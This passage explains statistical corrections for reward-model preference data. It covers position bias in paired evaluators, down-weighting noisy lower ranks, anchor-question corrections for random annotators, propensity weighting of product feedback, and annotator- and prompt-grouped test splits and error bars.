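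A single value of $b$ may also be too simple, because the position effect can change direction with the length of the list or the quality of the outputs. With 7,000 comparisons between similar outputs, the margin of error for $b$ is about 0.05. Estimating $b$ separately for each of ten kinds of task would roughly triple that margin.

An evaluator that reads both outputs together needs a different remedy because it can learn to score replies by their position. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes one that learned to give higher scores to the first reply. On average, the part of its score that depended on order was 1.5 times as large as the part that depended on content. Randomizing the order balanced this bias across examples but did not remove it from individual scores. Scoring each pair in both orders and taking half the difference solves this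 problem but doubles the computation.

### Giving lower ranks less weight

Developers who already have long rankings can estimate a separate scale factor for each place in the ranking, using the model that Hausman and Ruud applied to consumer rankings. This gives choices near the bottom less influence on the scores if they are noisier. For nine outputs, it adds only seven parameters to the model.

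Bradley and Daly recommend the simpler option of using only the choices for the first few places. In a ranking of nine, the first three choices contain 78% of the information if the scale factor falls by 20% per place, but only 42% if it stays constant. It is therefore worth estimating the decline before discarding the later choices, and checking the estimate with repeated judgements from the bottom of the list.

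### Correcting for random answers

Some people rank without paying attention to the options. With random order, their answers do not favour any output, but they make real preferences look weaker. The political scientists Atsusaka and Kim developed a correction that uses an *anchor question*, a ranking question with a known answer, placed next to the real one. If a share $c$ of people answer it correctly, the estimated share who answer at random is

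$$\hat{\pi} = 1 - \frac{c - 1/K!}{1 - 1/K!}.$$

The term 1/K! accounts for people who get the right order by luck.

They asked 1,082 Americans to rank their political party, race, gender and religion by importance to their identity. The anchor question asked the same people to rank a household, a neighbourhood, a city or town and a state by size. About 69.7% answered correctly, which gives a $\hat{\pi}$ of 31.6%. If 60% of all rankings place A above B, the corrected share is

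$$\frac{0.60 - 0.316/2}{1 - 0.316} \approx 65\%.$$

In their data, the correction made the gap between the average ranks of gender and party about 1.4 to 1.55 times as large.

The method assumes that people answer the anchor question and the real question at random equally often. For AI outputs, an anchor question might ask annotators to rank a good answer, one with a clear error, one on the wrong topic and one that is gibberish. An annotator could easily get this right but still guess when she ranks four similar stories, and the correction would then be too small. She might also recognise the anchor question as a test and take more care with it. The correction overlaps with the one for swapping errors, so applying both in full would correct for some of the same noise twice.

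Counting how many rankings match the order on the screen is another check, and it needs no anchor question. If four items appear in random order and that order doesn't affect the answers, about 1 in 24 rankings (4.2%) should match it, and the same share should exactly reverse it. In the identity survey, 8.8% matched it and 6.7% reversed it. Developers can run this check on an existing dataset if they saved the screen order.

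### Feedback from deployed products

When feedback comes from users of a product, an output's position can determine whether they see it at all. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects for this in clicks on search results by dividing the weight of each click by its *propensity*, the probability that the user looked at a result in that position.

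Suppose a chatbot shows answer A and hides answer B behind a button that 20% of users press. If 30% of the people who read either answer give it a thumbs up, then out of 1,000 users, A receives 300 votes and B receives 60. B's propensity, the probability that a user sees it, is 0.2, so each of its votes counts five times, and both answers end up with 300. B's corrected total is much less certain than A's, with a standard error of about 38 votes compared with 14.

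Joachims and colleagues estimated propensities on a search engine for scientific articles by swapping the top result with a randomly chosen lower one for some searches. If the usual top result gets half as many clicks in fifth place, users are half as likely to look there as at the top. The researchers trained one ranking system with a correction for these propensities and another without it, then mixed the two systems' results in live searches. Users clicked more on results from the corrected system in 95 searches and from the other in 60, with 102 ties.

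In simulations, the uncorrected system barely improved with more clicks, while the corrected one approached the performance of a system trained on complete human ratings. With little data, however, the uncorrected system did better because a few heavily weighted clicks could distort the corrected one. Capping the weights reduced this problem but introduced some bias. Overestimating small propensities was also safer than underestimating them.

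The basic method corrects for whether people see an output. It would need an extra term to account for users who read both answers but trust the first one more. It also does not correct for who chooses to leave feedback, which is a serious limitation if most satisfied users never press the thumbs-up button.

### Test sets and error bars

Developers should put all the comparisons from one prompt in either the training set or the test set. If a developer instead splits rankings of nine outputs into pairs and randomly holds out 10% of the pairs for testing, almost every output in the test set would also appear in the training set. About three-quarters of the test labels would also follow logically from the training labels, because rankings are transitive. Test accuracy would therefore be misleadingly high.

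Developers have to hold out annotators as well as prompts to test whether a reward model works for new annotators. If every annotator judges every prompt, holding out a fifth of each leaves 64% of the data for training and 4% for testing, with 32% unused. That is a large loss for a small dataset, so some teams may prefer to run two tests, one with new prompts and one with new annotators.

Error bars should reflect the same groups. The sandwich formula from earlier treats each annotator's work as one unit when G is the gradient summed over everything she judged. In the experiments by Robinson and colleagues, grouping by person made standard errors 1.43 times as large for rankings of four and 1.78 times for rankings of six. Correlation within each ranking would account for factors of only 1.29 and 1.53, so each person's judgements were also correlated across rankings.

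A *bootstrap* is an alternative that does not require gradients. The developer randomly draws annotators with replacement, keeps all the work of each one drawn, recalculates the result and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. Retraining a large reward model hundreds of times would take too much compute, but recalculating a finished model's test accuracy takes little. The margin of error for that accuracy reflects only the choice of test data, not how much the model would change with different training data.

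Prompts need the same treatment, because several annotators may misread the same difficult question. A developer can resample both annotators and prompts in each round of the bootstrap, which usually makes the error bars somewhat wider than necessary. Both methods become unreliable with few annotators. InstructGPT had only about 40, so more rankings from the same people would have revealed little about how a different group would judge.
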